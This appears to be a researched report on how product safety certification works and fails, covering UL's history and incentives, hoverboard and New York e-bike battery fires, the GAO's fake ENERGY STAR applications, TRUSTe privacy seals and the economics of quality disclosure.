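The authorised history dates the label service to 1906, but Wernick's *Underwriters Laboratories, Inc* dates the first fire-extinguisher label and the factory inspections to 1905, which agrees with Merrill's count in 1914. UL Research Institutes' *Lessons Learned From Chicago’s Tragic Iroquois Theatre Fire* connects the label with the 1903 fire, which killed 602 people. The theatre had advertised itself as fireproof, and ticket buyers had no way to check that its extinguishers were tubes of baking soda or that its asbestos safety curtain contained a good deal of wood pulp.

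Manufacturers used about 40 million labels in 1913 and 50 million in 1915. By 1923 they were using 50 million a month, twelve times the 1915 rate. Much of the growth must have come from the spread of electricity, since every labelled item counts separately. The figures show that manufacturers wanted the label, but not whether products became safer.

Makers could also sell products without UL's mark. Electric irons went on sale in 1912 and soon became popular, although early models often started fires. According to Wernick, UL didn't "list" an iron, meaning pass it and allow it to carry the mark, until 1926, when it tested one with automatic temperature control. UL refused to lower its standard during those fourteen years, but people kept buying the irons.

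### Who paid and who governed

UL stopped depending on the insurers' money in 1917, according to its authorised history, or in 1916, according to Lytton. The National Board wanted the change because it was worried about lawsuits. Merrill wanted outsiders to see UL as independent, and he complained that the Board's publicity exaggerated how much it contributed. From then on, manufacturers' fees funded UL.

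UL's main safeguard was that a manufacturer paid the same test fee whether its product passed or failed. UL banned its staff from accepting gifts, and in larger regions it moved inspectors between routes to prevent "unconscious carelessness". But manufacturers also paid for labels, which only products that had passed could carry, so UL earned more from a pass than from a failure. Label income was substantial enough for UL's 1933 annual report to describe its 45% fall between 1929 and 1932.

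Insurers still controlled UL. At the time of a tax dispute over its 1937 income, 13 of its 15 trustees were officers of insurance companies. Manufacturers paid for the tests, but most of the people overseeing the laboratory worked for companies that would lose money if it passed dangerous products. This was probably a stronger safeguard than the fee rule. UL's oversight resembled that of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, although insurers also fund the institute.

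UL claimed a tax exemption as a charitable or scientific body, but in 1943 a federal appeals court ruled against it. The court said that the benefit to the public was incidental and that UL's work was "science for the sake of business". Congress changed the tax law in 1954 to give UL its exemption. The court's description of the incentives was still fair, but an organisation can protect people from fires even when its motive is to reduce financial losses.

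### What made the mark hard to refuse

No general federal law requires a manufacturer to put the UL mark on a toaster, but in practice many companies have had little choice. *Setting Safety Standards* (Cheit, 1990), a political scientist's study of private and government safety rules, calls many supposedly voluntary standards "actually coercive".

Insurers were the first to push for UL approval. UL published its first list of approved electrical fittings in 1898, and fire insurers came to require UL-approved materials in the buildings they covered. In the early 1920s, aircraft owners needed an airworthiness certificate from UL to get insurance. By 1990, some insurers were charging manufacturers more for product-liability cover if their products were tested by a laboratory other than UL.

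Building and electrical codes gave UL's mark legal force. In 1914 UL agreed to cooperate with the National Board and the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), which writes fire-safety codes, on rules for installing equipment. Under the agreement, UL alone would judge whether a device was suitable. Local governments then adopted many of these codes, and by 1990 the NFPA's electrical code was law in virtually every state.

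Some cities went further and made UL listing mandatory. UL opened a laboratory in San Francisco in 1923, and within a few years Portland and Los Angeles had passed ordinances requiring a UL listing for every electrical product sold there.

Cheit reports that by 1990 J. C. Penney and other large retailers also wrote private safety standards into their purchase orders, and that people in the field commonly said it was "impossible" to sell an electrical appliance in America without a UL listing.

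The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), founded in 1970, requires certification for many kinds of electrical equipment used at work. Its present system for recognising testing laboratories dates from 1988. Employers can accept other laboratories' marks, so the system supports certification in general more than UL in particular. Wake Tech's *Safety Standards Label Verification*, a 2026 procedure from an American college, lists about twenty product directories where staff can check a label, one of which is UL's.

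Most woodstoves were sold without independent certification when these pressures were weak. In the mid-1970s, only a few places required certified stoves, and at most a quarter of those on sale were independently certified. The share rose from about 10% in 1978 to around 80% by 1981. Building codes and liability insurers were part of the reason, but Cheit gives much of the credit to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), a federal agency that was considering its own rule for stoves at the time.

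Products with the UL mark do have the "huge market advantage" Shana Mansbach describes, but shoppers didn't create all of it. A city ordinance or a retailer's contract can make a mark valuable even if no customer looks for it.

### The critics of voluntary standards

The most important official criticism came from the National Commission on Product Safety, which President Johnson appointed to study everyday hazards in the home. The historical paper *Governing Safety* recounts that the commission held 22 days of hearings between 1968 and 1970, many of them about what companies and non-profits such as UL were doing without federal intervention. In its final report in 1970, the commission found that industry's voluntary standards covered too few hazards, tolerated too much risk, and neglected predictable behaviour, especially by children. Congress created the CPSC two years later.

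UL had helped set up a consumer advisory council in 1967, but an advisory role gave consumers little power over standards. The better reply to the commission is that its alternative covered very little. In 1984 the CPSC had 21 active standards, many of them inherited from older laws, while UL had more than 500.

Cheit compared government and private rules for woodstoves, gas heaters, grain elevators and aircraft fire safety. UL wrote the private standard for woodstoves. Its engineers ran each stove at high heat and measured the temperature of nearby walls. To pass, the walls' exposed surfaces could get no more than 117°F hotter than the room. The engineers also swung a two-inch steel ball against any glass door. A UL engineer told Cheit that the ball was meant to imitate a knock from a poker, and that the chosen swing "seemed about right". UL used a similar test for portable video recorders.

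A much bigger gap in the standard was that UL didn't test how much creosote a stove produced. Creosote is a flammable tar that builds up in chimneys, and about 60% of fires related to woodstoves involved it. UL's test fires burned hot and used very dry wood, both of which keep creosote down. Some consultants thought that designing a stove to pass could make the problem worse in ordinary use. UL argued that creosote depended mainly on how people used their stoves. One of its engineers said that UL would develop a test if industry asked for one and paid for it.

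The government's rule was no better. The CPSC took up the subject in 1977 after a retired chemist who sold stoves complained about their labels. It eventually required warnings and installation instructions, most of which UL's standard already covered, and did nothing about creosote production either. At most about 70% of stoves complied with the CPSC's rule, and possibly fewer than half, while roughly 80% complied with UL's voluntary standard. UL visited manufacturers about four times a year and could withdraw a mark they needed. The CPSC had trouble reaching the small family firms that made many of the stoves.

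Cheit judged a standard reasonable if it had more than trivial benefits and its costs didn't greatly exceed them. By that test, two of the four government standards were reasonable and two were too strict. Of the four private standards, two were reasonable, including UL's, one was too strict, and one was too lax. Cheit thought the private sector was more likely to be too lax, although four cases are too few to settle the matter. Lytton cites this work as finding that private standards, when they weren't reasonable, were more often too strict, but Cheit's results don't support that.

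Nobody knew whether certified woodstoves caused fewer fires. Fire reports almost never recorded the type of stove, and none of the databases separated certified stoves from the rest, so the case for UL's woodstove mark rested on engineering judgement and good compliance. Kahane, by contrast, could compare crash-test scores with deaths because both cars in a collision were on record.

### Federal Pacific's circuit breakers

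A circuit breaker cuts off the current when a circuit is overloaded, before the wires get hot enough to start a fire. Federal Pacific Electric sold Stab-Lok breakers with UL labels. In 1979 Reliance Electric, a subsidiary of Exxon, bought the company. In 1980 Reliance told the CPSC that many of the breakers didn't fully meet UL's requirements.

Reliance Electric (1980) announced that Federal Pacific appeared to have obtained UL labels for most of its breakers "through improper practices". LegalReader's *Controversial Circuit Breakers Still in Millions of Homes* (2018) quotes a 1982 filing in which the company used the words "deceptive and improper". In *Hazardous FPE Circuit Breakers and Panels*, the engineer Jesse Aronstein says Federal Pacific cheated on its tests for years and put UL labels on breakers that didn't reliably meet the standard. He cites a court finding in a New Jersey class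 action.

How dangerous the breakers were is less certain. According to CPSC (1983), the agency's own tests confirmed that the breakers failed some of UL's calibration tests, which check whether a breaker carries its rated current and cuts out in time when overloaded. Reliance argued that the failures posed no danger in normal household use. The agency didn't have enough data to accept or reject this claim. Getting the data would have cost several million dollars out of an annual budget of $34 million, so the agency closed the case. In 2011 it added a note warning readers that closing the case was not a finding that the breakers were safe.

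UL can fairly say that its customer deceived it and that the breakers failed a standard meant to catch them. But repeated factory inspections are supposed to reveal when a company is labelling products that don't comply, and the new owner, rather than UL, reported the problem to the government. Cheit wrote in 1990 that UL had been "remarkably free of scandals", which looks too generous in light of this case.

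The fraud was also more damaging because people trusted the UL label. A buyer or electrician who saw it on a breaker had no particular reason to test the breaker, and faulty breakers carried the same label as sound ones.

### What a pass can tell a buyer

Some admirers see UL as proof that markets can keep products safe. Mises Daily's *What Keeps Us Safe?* (1996) called it "an unsung hero of the market economy". The Cato Institute (2022) uses UL as an example of separation, in which some firms sell goods with evidence of quality and others without it, and buyers choose between them at different prices.

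That description applies only when products without the mark are also on sale. It fits woodstoves in 1978, when the large majority were uncertified, but not microwave ovens or televisions, which Cheit found were all UL-listed. The mark couldn't help anyone choose between two microwave ovens, though it may have kept worse ones out of the shops.

When a product lacks the mark, a buyer can't tell whether it failed the test or was never submitted, because failures stay private.

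Whether a product passes also depends on the tester's assumptions about how people will use it. The magazine *Consumer Reports* marked down a stove because sparks escaped through its air inlets, even though the stove met UL's standard. UL didn't count the sparks as a fault because it assumed that owners would follow the installation instructions and put a protective surface under the stove. Both testers could be right, but a buyer who knew only that the stove had passed would not know that its safety depended on that surface.

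The mark covers only the hazards that somebody thought to test. Merrill's first report was correct that asbestos paper doesn't burn, but even a careful fire test could not have revealed the harm asbestos did to lungs. UL's authorised history acknowledges that fire-safety experts, including UL, helped make asbestos popular in homes and schools, where inhaling its fibres later proved deadly. It adds that asbestos saved many lives from fire, which is plausible.

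### A for-profit tester since 2012

UL remained a non-profit until 1 January 2012, when it moved its testing and certification business into a for-profit company, UL LLC, under a non-profit parent. The parent kept the work on standards and public education. Lytton, who interviewed a senior UL executive, reports that UL made the change to compete with for-profit laboratories.

In June 2022 the group reorganised its public identity around three bodies, according to doc.surf's *UL safety organization*. Two are non-profits: UL Research Institutes does safety research, and UL Standards & Engagement publishes standards, including those for lithium batteries. The third, UL Solutions, is a commercial business that tests and certifies products. It sold shares to the public in 2024 and now offers a certificate for AI products under a document called UL 3115. The two non-profits are still closely connected,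 with Brady signing *129 Years* as both president of UL Research Institutes and chair of the UL Standards & Engagement board.

The change in 2012 made UL's commercial interest more obvious, but for more than a century UL had earned label fees only from products that passed. Competition between laboratories may matter more. UL had only 28% of the woodstove market in 1981, and its rivals certified stoves to UL's standard. Studies by the National Bureau of Standards found that some of them applied it far less strictly than others. A manufacturer with a weak product has reason to look for the most lenient laboratory. OSHA sets minimum requirements for the laboratories it recognizes, but someone comparing two certified products with different marks can't tell from the marks which laboratory was stricter.

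## Hoverboards and electric bicycles

Fathom cites UL's work on lithium batteries as a precedent for certifying AI companies. Hoverboards and electric bicycles run on these batteries, and both became common in homes faster than certification did. An overcharged or damaged lithium-ion battery can heat itself until it explodes and starts a self-sustaining fire.

### The hoverboard fires

A hoverboard is a two-wheeled electric board that the rider steers by leaning. Retailers began selling them widely in mid-2015, and on the Monday after Thanksgiving, eBay alone took nearly 7,500 orders. Business Insider's *Amazon is pulling hoverboards from its site because they keep exploding* reports that London's fire brigade had already warned about them in October, after two fires in two weeks. By early December, British officials had seized more than 15,000.

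| Date | Step | Months since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2015 | London Fire Brigade issues its warning | – |
| 14 December 2015 | News breaks that Amazon wants safety documents from sellers | 1.7 |
| 2 February 2016 | UL starts accepting hoverboards for certification under a new standard, UL 2272 | 1.6 |
| 18 February 2016 | The CPSC, the federal product-safety agency, writes to makers and sellers | 0.5 |
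| 10 May 2016 | UL certifies the first hoverboard | 2.7 |
| 6 July 2016 | Ten firms recall about 501,000 hoverboards | 1.9 |

*Amazon Is Cracking Down on Unsafe Hoverboards* (Snyder, 2015) reports that the documents Amazon asked for included proof of compliance with two battery standards, UN 38.3 and UL 1642. No standard yet existed for a complete hoverboard, and a battery that passes on its own can still overheat if the charger or circuit board doesn't manage it properly. Swagway, one of the biggest brands, said that its boards complied. In July 2016 it recalled 267,000 of them after 42 reports of problems with their battery packs, according to *Swagway Recalls Self Balancing Scooters Hoverboards* (CPSC, 2016).

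Some hoverboards carried a UL mark anyway. *Statement from U.S. CPSC Chairman Elliot F. Kaye* (2016) warned on 20 January that any such mark was "at best misleading" and might be counterfeit. A real mark misled buyers who took it to cover the whole board when UL had certified only a component, such as the power supply.

UL issued a standard for the whole board, UL 2272, within two weeks of that warning. It probably saved a good deal of time by issuing the standard as an "outline of investigation" and leaving wider agreement on the requirements for later. UL (2016) describes the tests. Engineers overcharge and short-circuit the electrical system with one of its protections already disabled, and the battery must not explode, catch fire or rupture. They also splash, shake and crush the board, and drop it three times onto concrete from about a metre.

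The CPSC sent its letter 16 days after UL began accepting hoverboards for testing, before UL had certified any. Howell (2016), the agency's acting head of compliance, urged firms to meet "voluntary safety standards", including UL 2272. But he added that his staff considered boards that didn't meet them defective, and that the agency might seize them at the border or seek a recall. The standard was still formally voluntary, but a company that ignored it now risked losing its stock.

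Amazon removed all hoverboards from its site within days, according to Consumerist's *Hoverboards Vanish From Amazon… Again* (2016). Six airlines and the US Postal Service had already refused to carry the boards in December (Retail Dive), and more than 60 airlines eventually banned them. Delta explained that manufacturers did not consistently disclose the size or power of their batteries (Fortune, 2016). It treated the missing information much as Milgrom's sceptical buyer would, with good reason, since a fire in the cabin would endanger everyone on board.

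Ninebot, Segway's parent company, received the first certificate, and certified boards were back on Amazon by June. Fortune (2016) reported that month that Segway had decided to launch its new board despite hoverboards' damaged reputation and had made safety a selling point. Of the hoverboard companies, Segway came closest to competing on a test result. The advantage can't have lasted long, because the CPSC expected every seller to meet the same standard. When Swagway recalled its boards, it offered owners credit towards its new models, which by then had UL 2272 certificates.

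CPSC's *Self-Balancing Scooters/Hoverboards Recalled by 10 Firms Due to Fire Hazard* (2016) records at least 99 incidents of batteries overheating, smoking, catching fire or exploding. Shops sold the recalled boards until May 2016, about three months after the letter.

### Whether the hoverboard standard worked

The CPSC had reports of 52 hoverboard fires between 1 December 2015 and 17 February 2016, or about 20 a month. In a second letter, Robert Kaye (2018), who had taken over from Howell, counted 283 fires and overheating incidents from the same starting date to 2 February 2018. Subtracting the first 52 leaves 231 in just under two years, or about 10 a month. The later count also includes overheating without a fire, so the monthly rate of reported fires probably fell by more than half.

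Some of that decline would have happened without a standard, because owners returned recalled boards and children who got one for Christmas in 2015 had presumably lost interest by 2017. Kaye also wrote in his letter that the incidents "overwhelmingly" involved boards that did not comply with UL 2272. This is encouraging, but its significance depends on what share of the boards still in use were non-compliant. If non-compliant boards accounted for nine in ten incidents and also nine in ten boards in use, the standard would have made no difference. The CPSC gave no figure for either share.

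Many older boards probably stayed in use, given that half a million had been recalled. In March 2017 two children in Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, died in a house fire that local officials blamed on a charging hoverboard. The board did not comply with the standard, which by then had existed for 13 months.

### New York makes certification a condition of sale

Electric bicycles had a standard at a much earlier stage of their adoption than hoverboards did. In December 2016, UL (2016) announced an update to UL 2849, its e-bike standard, which covers the bike's whole electrical system. UL 2271 covers the battery pack, which riders often buy as a spare or replacement. A rider who puts a cheap replacement pack into a certified bike loses much of the protection that certification provides, since nobody has tested the two together. UL 2272 now applies to electric scooters as well as hoverboards, and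 according to UL Standards & Engagement, these products have to withstand heat, water and vibration.

Companies could ignore these standards, and many did. The CPSC wrote to more than 2,000 manufacturers and importers, asking them to comply and threatening enforcement, as it had with hoverboards. In New York City, delivery workers had bought e-bikes in large numbers during the pandemic, and battery fires rose from 44 in 2020 to 104 in 2021, according to THE CITY (2022), a local news site. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 39* (2023) went further than the CPSC and banned the sale, lease or rental of e-bikes, scooters and their batteries unless an accredited laboratory had certified them to the relevant UL standard. The council enacted it on 20 March 2023, and it took effect on 16 September, nearly seven years after UL's announcement.

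The Fire Department of New York (FDNY) has counted battery fires since 2020. Bicycle Retailer (2023) gives the department's figures for 2022, FDNY's *Local Law 40 of 2023* (2024) gives those for 2023, and FDNY's *Local Law 40 of 2023* (2025) gives those for 2024. Khalifeh's *Battery found at deadly Sunset Park fire days after similar blaze* (2026) gives the figures for 2025.

| Year | Battery fires | Fires in buildings | Injuries | Deaths |
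|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 44 | – | – | – |
| 2021 | 104 | – | 79 | 4 |
| 2022 | 220 | 162 | 147 | 6 |
| 2023 | 268 | 178 | 150 | 18 |
| 2024 | 279 | 144 | 99 | 6 |
| 2025 | 292 | at least 149 | 51 | 1 |
| 2026, to November | 423 | 161 | at least 70 | 9 |

Most of the 2026 figures come from Hanssen, Webb and Shwe's interview with the department's leaders, *FDNY grapples with lithium-ion danger, EMS shortages and a building collapse* (2026). The injury count dates from early November and comes from EconoTimes' *New York City Battery Fires Reach 406 as Council Sets Safety Hearing* (2026). The count of nine deaths appears to leave out six people who died in a house fire in Sunset Park, Brooklyn, that month. Investigators found batteries there, but in mid-November they were still investigating whether the batteries had started the fire.

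### How much credit certification deserves

UL Standards & Engagement, which publishes the standards, presents the fall from 18 deaths to one as a result of writing the standards into law. This is hard to accept because certification is supposed to prevent battery fires, and the total number of fires increased in both years after the law took effect. New York may have had more e-bikes each year, so the risk from each one could still have fallen, but nobody can tell without a count of the bikes in use.

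Deaths are a poor measure of a law's effect because a single fire can change the annual total greatly. One e-bike fire in the Bronx killed four of the nine people who died in 2026. Between 2024 and 2025, deaths fell from six to one, although the number of fires in buildings did not fall. Injuries are a steadier measure, and they fell by a third in 2024 and by almost half in 2025, so safety probably improved.

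The fire department attributed the 2024 figures to safety messages, inspections, community outreach and a $1 million advertising campaign (FDNY, 2025). It advised people to store and charge batteries outdoors where possible. The share of fires that happened outside buildings rose from a third in 2023 to almost half in 2024, which is consistent with people following that advice. Certification wouldn't explain this shift, because it doesn't affect where a battery catches fire.

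The department's inspectors visited 585 e-bike shops in 2024, a quarter more than the year before. These inspections overlap with certification, because a ban on uncertified batteries has little effect if nobody checks the shops. The city also raised the penalties for illegal sales in 2024 and required online sellers to show proof of certification. Its other plans went less well. The mayor's battery trade-in programme ran only in 2025, according to The Riverdale Press' *Sanchez and city council hold hearing on lithium ion-battery safety* (2026), and public cabinets for swapping batteries are not due until 2028. Advice about charging could prevent only some fires, since 59% of the 2023 fires began in batteries that were not charging.

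The sharp rise in fires in 2026 doesn't prove that certification failed, either. By late November there had been 167 more fires than at the same point in 2025, but only 12 of those were in buildings. Daniel Flynn, the first deputy commissioner, attributed much of the increase to better reporting and to people throwing batteries away with their rubbish. Lebowitz (2026), in *'Everyone Should Be Furious'*, found 87 battery fires in garbage trucks by mid-October.

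Certification probably contributed to the fall in injuries, but it was too new and covered too few of the batteries in use to explain most of the fall. A better estimate of its effect would require knowing which of the burned batteries were certified. The department's 2023 report breaks down the fires by borough but not by certification, much as fire reports on woodstoves rarely recorded the type of stove.

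### Fake marks, old batteries and distant sellers

A counterfeit mark costs almost nothing to print, so an unsafe firm can afford it as easily as a safe one, and the mark no longer works as a costly signal. UL responded to fake marks on hoverboards by adding holographic labels and directing retailers to its online directory of certified products. A large retailer can be expected to check the directory, but a parent buying a present from a mall kiosk probably won't. New York officials have complained more about batteries with no certificate than about fake marks.

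Local Law 39 applies when somebody sells, leases or rents a product, so riders could keep the uncertified batteries they already had. Streetsblog NYC (2025) reports that most of the batteries people bought in 2020 and 2021 were wearing out by 2023, the year with the most deaths. Some of the later improvement may therefore have come from people no longer using the worst batteries. Delivery workers may recharge a battery several times a day, which wears it out quickly. Adrian Kombe, whose company is developing a device to detect failing batteries, told Lebowitz that many were wearing out in 2026. In 2025 the city sought the power to confiscate unsafe batteries, which would have taken working equipment from some of its poorest workers.

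The law also applies only within the city, so a New Yorker can buy an uncertified e-bike in New Jersey and ride it home (*What to Know About E-Bikes in New York City*). Even there, three years after the law took effect, inspectors who visited more than 200 shops in August and September 2026 issued over 130 violations, some only for failing to display safety information. Flynn wants a federal ban on importing dangerous batteries, and the firefighters' union is also campaigning for mandatory federal rules (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Fire fighters' union pushes battery safety rules after deadly NYC fires*, 2026).

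The CPSC had an easier job with hoverboards because a few companies controlled much of the trade. Amazon was the leading supplier early in the holiday season, and Swagway accounted for more than half of the recalled boards. At the agency's request, Alibaba also began requiring certificates from sellers on its two marketplaces.

### Who supplied the pressure

Hoverboard buyers did little to demand certification. Fortune reported in January 2016 that sales hadn't slowed despite the fires, though part of its evidence was eBay's figure from November. The pressure to certify came from airlines, retailers and the CPSC. Amazon says it acted first, after only 17 customer complaints, and offered refunds before any agency had declared the boards unsafe. The dates support this, but Amazon had put some boards back on sale by February and removed them all again only after the CPSC's letter.

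Neither buyers nor retailers applied enough pressure to make e-bike certification normal, so the city had to require it. Robert Tucker, then the fire commissioner, told the city council that uncertified batteries "tend to be less expensive and therefore more attractive for purchasers" (citymeetings.nyc (2025)). Many of those purchasers were delivery workers who needed a battery to earn a living.

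Better information might not have changed buyers' minds. Suppose a certified battery costs $200 more than an uncertified one and prevents $300 of expected harm, $120 to the buyer's household and $180 to the neighbours. The certified battery is worth the extra $200 to the building as a whole. But a buyer who fully understands the risk is still $80 better off on average with the uncertified one, and the neighbours have no say in the purchase.

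Neighbours can bear a large share of the harm from a battery fire in a New York apartment building. A battery fire in one high-rise in November 2022 injured more than three dozen people, and firefighters had to use ropes to rescue people from a 20th-storey window (FOX 5 NY's *Why fires caused by batteries are a big concern in NYC*). Most of the injured presumably lived in other apartments and had no say in which battery the owner bought.

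## Certificates and labels that failed to separate good firms from bad

New York's battery law relies on a laboratory testing batteries before shops sell them. A label can look just as official without testing by anyone outside the company, as much of ENERGY STAR, the American government's voluntary label for energy-saving products, did for years. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) created it in 1992 for computers and monitors, and ran it jointly with the Department of Energy from 1996. Products generally had to be 10% to 25% more efficient than the legal minimum. By 2009 the programme had approved more than 40,000 models from over 2,400 manufacturers.

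### A petrol-powered alarm clock

GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes how investigators invented four manufacturers, with websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones, to try to get the ENERGY STAR label. All four became ENERGY STAR partners within two weeks and could download the logo before they had any approved products. The investigators then submitted 20 fictitious products, with made-up figures that met the programme's requirements.

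| Products submitted | Approved | Rejected | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 that needed no outside check | 14 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 that needed an outside check | 1 | 2 | 1 |

One of the approved products was the Black Gold, an 18-inch-tall clock radio that ran on petrol. Its description called it "easy on your electric bill, and surprisingly quiet". EPA officials thought that probably nobody had read the description, because an automated system handled the application and flagged only unusual figures. The programme approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes. When a dehumidifier's figures looked too good, staff emailed the fake manufacturer to check them, and approved the product after it confirmed they were right.

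An outside check worked only if someone contacted the tester. Staff rejected a ventilating fan after finding that the trade body named on the form had never tested it. But they approved a fake company's air cleaner, which the company's website showed as a space heater with a feather duster attached. The application lacked the required UL file number, and staff approved it because the company assured them by email that the product met the standard.

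The audit shows that a company could get the label by lying, but not how many real manufacturers did. Real manufacturers had more to lose than GAO's fictitious ones, and some tested their rivals' products. After competitors complained about LG's refrigerators, the Department of Energy investigated LG's testing methods and later ordered it to remove the label from some models. LG challenged this in court. GAO did not examine whether checks on products already in shops worked.

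Lying could still be lucrative, because some labelled products qualified for tax credits or for state rebates backed by nearly $300 million of federal money, and federal agencies generally had to buy products with the label or a similar designation. Real companies wrote to two of the fake firms asking to buy from them. Some application forms warned that false statements were a crime, but they cited the wrong part of the federal code.

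### Outside testing since 2011

In September 2009, six months before GAO published its audit, the two agencies had agreed to require laboratory tests. Since 1 January 2011, an outside certifier has had to approve each product, using results from a laboratory that the EPA recognises. A manufacturer's own laboratory can qualify if a certifier supervises or witnesses its work, according to Cristal Standards, a certification company. The ENERGY STAR verification rules also require certifiers to retest at least 10% of the models they have certified.

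Some manufacturers complained about the cost and said they might submit fewer products. GAO's *Energy Star* (2011) also reports that many companies said they needed the label to sell in many markets, so they saw a programme that could take it away as starting to resemble regulation, but without an independent body to hear appeals. Many also disliked a pilot scheme that singled out the most efficient models, because it would create two classes of labelled product. GAO's interviews did not cover a representative sample, but they suggest that companies can value a certificate while opposing any higher ranking among certified products.

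Compliance now looks fairly good. According to the EPA's *ENERGY STAR® Labeled Products* (2024), certifiers retested 1,218 models in 2023 and the agency disqualified 74, which it reports as 94% compliance. Lighting had 45 disqualifications in 132 tests, while all other products had 29 in 1,086. Some of the disqualified models had failed in an earlier year, so these figures don't give exact failure rates, but lighting was clearly much worse. According to ENERGY STAR's page on its integrity efforts, the EPA watches bulb makers with poor records more closely and publishes the names of disqualified models.

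The 94% doesn't show how much the reform raised compliance, since most manufacturers may have been honest before 2011. But the programme now has a way to find dishonest ones.

### Privacy seals on untrustworthy websites

TRUSTe sold websites a seal to reassure visitors about how the sites handled personal data. Companies founded it in the 1990s as an alternative to regulation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law. The FTC endorsed such seals in 1999, and Microsoft and eBay displayed TRUSTe's.

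Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked whether sites with the seal deserved more trust. He looked up ratings for about half a million of the most popular websites from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. Its software gave each sign-up form a different email address and counted the messages each address received, which showed which site had caused the junk mail. It also installed each site's downloads on a virtual computer and scanned for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

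| Popular websites | Number | Rated untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

Most sites with the TRUSTe seal were trustworthy, but an untrustworthy site was more than twice as likely as a trustworthy one to have the seal. A well-informed visitor should therefore have trusted a site slightly less on seeing it. Edelman checked whether TRUSTe's members looked worse only because SiteAdvisor is more likely to find problems on complicated websites. The difference shrank but remained statistically significant when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads.

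A lenient seal attracts the firms that most need to reassure customers. Suppose any firm can buy the seal for 3. A famous shop gains only 2 from it because visitors already trust the shop, while a dubious site gains 8, so only the dubious site buys it. In Spence's example, education separated the workers because it cost the better ones less. This seal costs every firm the same and benefits the worse firm more, so displaying it becomes a sign of a worse firm. Economists call this adverse selection.

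Visitors should eventually learn to ignore the seal, which would make it worthless to everyone, but Edelman suggests that they learn slowly, so later members can exploit the reputation that respectable early members built. TRUSTe's old membership lists fit this account. None of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later ratings, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. These figures rest on the assumption that sites had not changed their behaviour since joining.

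BBBOnLine, run by the Better Business Bureau, was stricter. Applicants had to belong to a local bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and BBBOnLine examined each one in detail. Three of its 287 members were untrustworthy, compared with about seven if they had been like other popular sites. That difference is too small to rule out chance.

The stricter seal was also less successful commercially. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy certificates and had a backlog of applicants. It later closed the scheme to new applicants. Websites had little reason to wait for a stricter seal if an easier one impressed visitors just as much.

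### TRUSTe's reply and the missed reviews

TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the study. It said 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and every successful applicant had to make changes first. It also argued that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy. This was a fair objection, because TRUSTe's rules did not stop a site from sending people hundreds of emails a week. But visitors who took the seal as a general sign of good behaviour would not have known that. TRUSTe added that, as an accreditation programme, it would "err on the side of rating companies as trustworthy".

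Edelman had named four certified sites with particularly bad practices. TRUSTe replied that Direct Revenue, which made advertising software, and MaxMoolah, a free-gift site, were no longer members, and that it had listed FunWebProducts by mistake. Webhancer, which made tracking software, kept its seal but would have to submit the software for a separate certification. In a comment below the reply, Carolyn Hodge wrote on TRUSTe's behalf that companies had left the programme because Edelman pointed them out.

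Edelman answered in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that MaxMoolah had held its seal for at least 13 months. After SiteAdvisor signed up at the site with a test address, that address received 485 emails a week.

In November 2014 TRUSTe settled FTC allegations that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it promised between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe said the missed reviews were under 10% of the total, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn. It had also let clients keep describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe paid $200,000, or less than $200 for each missed review, whereas at the time of Edelman's study it charged clients up to $7,999 a year. The case shows that a site could have a current seal without a recent review, though it doesn't prove that the sites TRUSTe failed to review were untrustworthy.

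### Salad dressings that kept quiet about fat

A company can also mislead buyers by saying nothing. Nutrition labels were voluntary on most American food until a 1990 law made them compulsory. The change is a good test of unraveling outside the laboratory because labels were cheap and buyers could believe them. If buyers assumed the worst about products without labels, every salad dressing except the fattiest should have had one before the law.

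*The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) compared salad dressing labels with supermarket scanner data from before and after a law made nutrition labels compulsory. Before the law, all the low-fat dressings had labels, while most of the higher-fat ones did not. The unlabelled dressings still varied widely in fat content. Once labels were compulsory, sales of the fattiest dressings fell significantly.

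Shoppers could use voluntary labels to identify low-fat dressings, but they could not tell which of the unlabelled dressings had the most fat. Fat content varied widely among the unlabelled dressings, which means that unraveling, the process in which firms with better products keep disclosing until only the worst products are unlabelled, had stopped early.

The fall in sales doesn't by itself prove that buyers had been naive, because even buyers who had correctly guessed the average fat content of unlabelled dressings would have reason to give up the fattiest ones once they saw the labels. The lack of labels on dressings that were only moderately fatty is better evidence of naivety, because their makers should have gained from a cheap label if buyers had been suspicious enough of unlabelled dressings. Buyers in the laboratory experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin also thought too highly of sellers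 who disclosed nothing.

Another possible explanation is that buyers' tastes differ. Dranove and Jin (2010), in their research review *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, point out that unraveling assumes all buyers want the same thing and will pay for more of it. Some people buy dressing for its taste and may not mind the fat, so the maker of a moderately fatty dressing might gain little from a label that advertised the fat to everyone else.

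### Why a certifier may set a low bar

*Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri 1999) shows that, under certain conditions, a certifier with no competitors earns the most by revealing only whether a product meets a minimum standard. In the earlier example of five firms with qualities 1 to 5, suppose buyers assume that any product without the certifier's seal has a quality of 1. If the certifier gives all five firms the same seal, buyers pay the average, 3, for a product with the seal. Each firm will then pay up to 2 for the seal, and the certifier collects 10.

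If the certifier published exact scores instead, firm 1 would gain nothing from a score and firm 2 would gain only 1. With a single fee, the certifier could collect at most 6, for instance by charging 2 and losing the two worst firms. It therefore earns more from a seal that gives buyers no information. Dranove and Jin note that a certifier able to charge more for better scores may choose to reveal everything.

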